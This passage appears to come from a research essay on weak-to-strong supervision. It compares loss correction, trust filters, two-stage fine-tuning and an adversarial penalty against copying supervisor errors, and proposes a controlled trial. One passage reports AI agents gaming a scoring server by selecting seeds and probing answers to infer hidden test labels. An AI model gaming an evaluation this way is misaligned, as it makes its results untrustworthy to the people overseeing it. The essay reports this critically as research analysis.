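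Larger students needed fewer true labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 true labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after only ten, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier training may have made this test unusually easy. These models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. If the trend holds, a penalty will have more difficulty beating direct training on 400 labels, at least on tasks that the student already knows how to do.

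Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, give the clearest warning about elaborate methods. On eight language datasets, they reexamined several techniques for learning from weak labels, which are inexpensive but error-prone labels such as those produced by keyword rules. The techniques appeared to need no true labels, but their developers had used true labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues made those choices with weak labels, the techniques barely outperformed the weak labels themselves.

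Zhu and colleagues then trained a pretrained language model directly on the true labels. On most classification tasks, 10 to 20 labels per class were enough to match or beat one of the best techniques, which used the same labels only to choose settings. Tagging names in text took 50 to 400 labeled sentences. They also let the techniques continue training on the true labels. Even with as few as five true labels per class, the techniques were then barely better than plain fine-tuning on weak labels followed by true ones. The running example has 200 true labels per class, so this two-stage method is the most important baseline for the penalty to beat.

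The baseline should be strong. Both methods depend on the 80 or so gold snippets that the supervisor got wrong, and direct training gives the student the right answer for each of them. The penalty only discourages outputs that reveal which snippets the supervisor got wrong, and on the other 320 it pushes the student away from a correct label. Zhu and colleagues report that further training on examples that contradict the weak labels reduces the bias a model has learned from those labels, and these 80 snippets are such examples.

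The penalty may have an advantage over the two-stage method because it acts while the student is learning from the weak labels. In the two-stage method, the student may learn the supervisor's errors from thousands of examples before it sees a true label, and a few hundred corrections then have to undo this. Whether preventing the errors works better than correcting them would have to be tested. The student can memorize the gold snippets under either method.

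### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, use the gold set to estimate P(W|Y), the supervisor's label frequencies for each true class. They then change what the weak labels measure. If the student gives a snippet a probability f of being correct, the chance that the supervisor passed it should be

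0.8f + 0.2(1 − f).

Training compares this number, instead of f, with the weak label. A student that is certain a snippet is correct now predicts an 80% chance that the supervisor passed it, so it can be fully confident in the truth without a large loss whenever the supervisor errs.

The gold examples in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments had no weak labels, so they trained a classifier on the weak labels and averaged its predictions over the gold examples of each class. In the running example, the gold snippets also have weak labels, so we can count the errors in each class directly. With 200 gold snippets per class, the standard error of a 20% error rate is about 2.8 percentage points.

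The next table shows their results for judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive, with about 390 true labels, or 5% of the data. In one test they replaced a share of the labels with random ones, so at most half became wrong. In the other they flipped a share of the labels, up to all of them. The figures are error rates averaged over eleven levels of corruption.

| Training | Random replacement | Inversion |
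|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| All labels, no correction | 27.5% | 50.2% |
| All labels, with correction | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The large gain in the last column comes largely from levels at which most labels are wrong, where the correction in effect flips them back. The middle column, where the gain is about 3 points, is closer to what a useful supervisor would give. The first row also shows how much direct training depends on pretraining. This network learned the task from scratch and did barely better than guessing with 390 true labels, while the pretrained models of Zhu and colleagues needed only a few dozen.

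These label errors were artificial and depended only on the true class. A weak model's errors depend on the input, as Burns and colleagues point out. Suppose the supervisor rejects the longest fifth of snippets, passes the shortest fifth, and judges the rest correctly. If length is unrelated to correctness, it is 80% accurate in each class, and a student can learn its rule exactly. The table gives the loss in bits for a student that copies this supervisor and for one that always gives the true label.

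| Training objective | Copier | Truthful student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, no correction | 0 | 0.722 |
| Weak labels, one error rate per class | 0.322 | 0.722 |
| Weak labels, error rates that depend on length | 0 | 0 |
| Weak labels plus conditional penalty at weight 2 | 1.444 | 0.722 |

After the correction with one error rate per class, the copier still assigns every weak label a probability of 80%, so its loss is −log₂ 0.8 = 0.322 bits. Copying helps somewhat less than before, but it is still the better strategy.

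If the correction lets error rates depend on length, the labels on very long and very short code no longer affect the loss, because the supervisor's answer there doesn't depend on the truth. The two students then have the same loss, and the student's general knowledge of code can determine which one training produces. This works only if someone has thought to include length in the correction. In theory, the conditional penalty's main advantage over its rivals is that it doesn't require anyone to name the pattern and is the only objective in the table that favors the truthful student outright.

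Loss correction has an advantage when the supervisor is lenient, as in the earlier example where the student learned to pass everything despite the conditional penalty. If the loss uses the right error rates and the supervisor's errors are random within each class, a truthful student reaches the lowest possible loss.

Hendrycks and colleagues also train directly on the gold examples, without any correction. They say that this lets the method handle some errors that depend on the input, but that most of its gains seem to come from the estimated error rates.

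### Learning which weak labels to trust

Another option is to leave out the weak labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network on the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer to predict whether the weak label is correct. They train the student only on the labels with the highest scores. The table compares this with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and on the same number of true labels.

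| Student and task | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B, general knowledge | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, general knowledge | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, competition mathematics | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| OLMo2 13B, chess puzzles | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, chess puzzles | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge, the results were statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels for five of eight students, and better for one. In the last row, the student also did better with the trusted labels than with the true ones, mainly because the filter selects better training examples. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the student on the selected puzzles with their true labels, it reached 43.6%, nearly the same as with the trusted weak labels. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but choosing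 equally easy puzzles at random didn't help the larger students.

The filter needs true labels to train on. For general knowledge and mathematics, these came from established benchmarks, and the filter then worked on different benchmarks with the same format. For chess, they came from puzzles of the same kind. Anyone with plenty of true labels for a related task could therefore train a filter on those and keep the gold set for something else, although the filter worked less well when the task's format changed.

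A filter trained only on the gold set would be weaker. On chess, a filter scored a random correct label above a random wrong one with probability 0.76 after training on 100 examples, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. With 400, we might expect about 0.8. If the scores of correct and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, using such a filter on the running example and keeping only the half of the weak labels it scores highest would lower their error rate from 20% to about 7%. That would be a large improvement for 400 expert labels, but the paper doesn't report how students perform with a filter this weak.

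The supervisor that judges the longest and shortest snippets by rule gets only half of those labels right, so an ideal filter would drop those snippets. The student would then have no examples of the error to copy, but it would have to generalize to very long and very short code from easier inputs.

True labels from the target task can also help decide how many weak labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured error rate, where n is the number of examples with true labels that pass the filter and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. If 200 pass and δ is 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, at most two of those 200 examples could have wrong weak labels. The filter would also need a separate set of true labels for training.

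### Using true labels to choose a method

True labels can also be useful outside training, for choosing between supervisors or methods. The two cases from Li and Cai that can be distinguished only with true labels involve two supervisors, and the better one in the first case is the worse one in the second. A student has a squared error of 4.25 if it learns from the better supervisor and 8.25 if it learns from the worse one. Averaging the two supervisors' labels gives an error of 2.25 in both cases, so in this construction it helps the student more than knowing which supervisor is better. The ideal weighting lowers the error only slightly further, to 2.

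*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a much larger search for better methods, which AI agents carried out at Anthropic in 2026. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

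The agents had no true labels in their workspaces, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the test set's true labels and returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed one answer at a time and inferred its true label from the change in the score. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about, but one submission per example, plus one for comparison, would reveal every label.

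The figure of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of what a method could achieve with 400 true labels and no further feedback. Results on other tasks are better evidence. After some retuning, the agents' best idea carried over to judging mathematical solutions and code. Another idea worked on mathematics but failed on code.

One of the agents' ideas is closely related to loss correction. It estimates a separate error rate for each example, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's prediction before training. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak label and that prediction into a probability for the true label. This reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chatbot replies. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's production system with Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the strong model's initial predictions,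 which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them would help.

The agents fitted the error rates without true labels. With a gold set, we could fit them directly, and 400 examples might be enough to estimate how they vary with a few features, such as length and confidence. If length were included, this would give the length-dependent correction in the table above.

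A small gold set is also a noisy way to choose between methods. For a student that is 88% accurate, 400 labels measure accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 points. If 20 equally good methods had unrelated measurement errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 3 points above its true accuracy. This exaggeration is smaller when the methods make similar mistakes, but it is larger for a penalty with many settings than for a method with few.

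### A decisive trial

A trial could settle whether the gold labels used for the penalty would be more useful elsewhere. Judging code is a suitable task because researchers can run extensive tests to find out which solutions are correct and hide the results from both models. Correct and faulty solutions should be equally common at each level of difficulty, as in the coding task of Wen and colleagues, so that difficulty alone doesn't predict whether a solution is correct.

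The trial would compare ten ways of training the student. The student would receive 10,000 weak labels and a random gold set of 100, 400 or 1,600 snippets. Three supervisors, all 80% accurate, would make different kinds of error. One would make errors at random, one would follow the length rule described above, and one would be an ordinary small language model.

| Training | Use of the gold set |
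|---|---|
| Weak labels only | None |
| True labels only | Training examples |
| Weak labels, then true labels | Training examples in a second stage |
| Trust filter | Learning which weak labels are wrong |
| Loss correction | Estimating P(W\|Y) |
| Conditional adversary | Computing the penalty |
| Conditional adversary, then true labels | Penalty first, training examples afterwards |
| Unconditional adversary | Same snippets, with the true label hidden from the adversary |
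| Adversary with shuffled weak labels | Same penalty, but with no real link between snippet and weak label |
| True labels for all 10,000 snippets | Ceiling for comparison |

The shuffled version would randomly exchange weak labels among gold snippets with the same true label, once, before training. This preserves the supervisor's error rates and the student's opportunity to memorize, but the adversary can no longer learn anything about copying. If the student improves just as much, the benefit comes from something else, such as added noise in training or true labels that reach the student through the adversary's gradient. The unconditional version tests whether giving the adversary the true label matters.

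Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the labels used to choose its settings should be taken from its gold set. Otherwise the trial would repeat the mistake that Zhu and colleagues found in earlier work.

The final test needs two sets of fresh snippets that are never used for tuning. One should resemble the training data, and the other should come from harder programming problems but have a similar range of lengths. With 5,000 snippets in a set and an 80% accurate supervisor, the equalized-odds gap has a standard error of at most 2.5 points. The ceiling model has never seen a weak label, so its gap shows how much of each student's gap comes from shared difficulty. A new adversary, trained on some of the fresh snippets and scored on the others, would detect copying that shows up only in the student's confidence.

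Five runs of each combination would take 350 training runs. Wen and colleagues report that fine-tuning their 4-billion-parameter student takes less than two hours, so the trial would need at most about 700 hours of computing, plus time for tuning and the adversaries' extra computation. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference in average accuracy between two methods has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and a 2-point advantage would be clear. Accuracy can vary much more with adversarial training, which would then need more runs.

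The most important comparison is between the two-stage method with and without the penalty in its first stage. The penalty is worth having if it raises accuracy on the harder snippets when errors follow the length rule or come from the small model, and if the shuffled version doesn't. Random errors have no pattern to copy, so an equal gain there would point to some other cause. If the gap closes but accuracy doesn't rise, the student's outputs probably no longer show how confident it is, or it makes more errors on easy snippets. If the penalty helps only with 1,600 gold labels, it should also give higher accuracy than using those labels as ordinary training examples.
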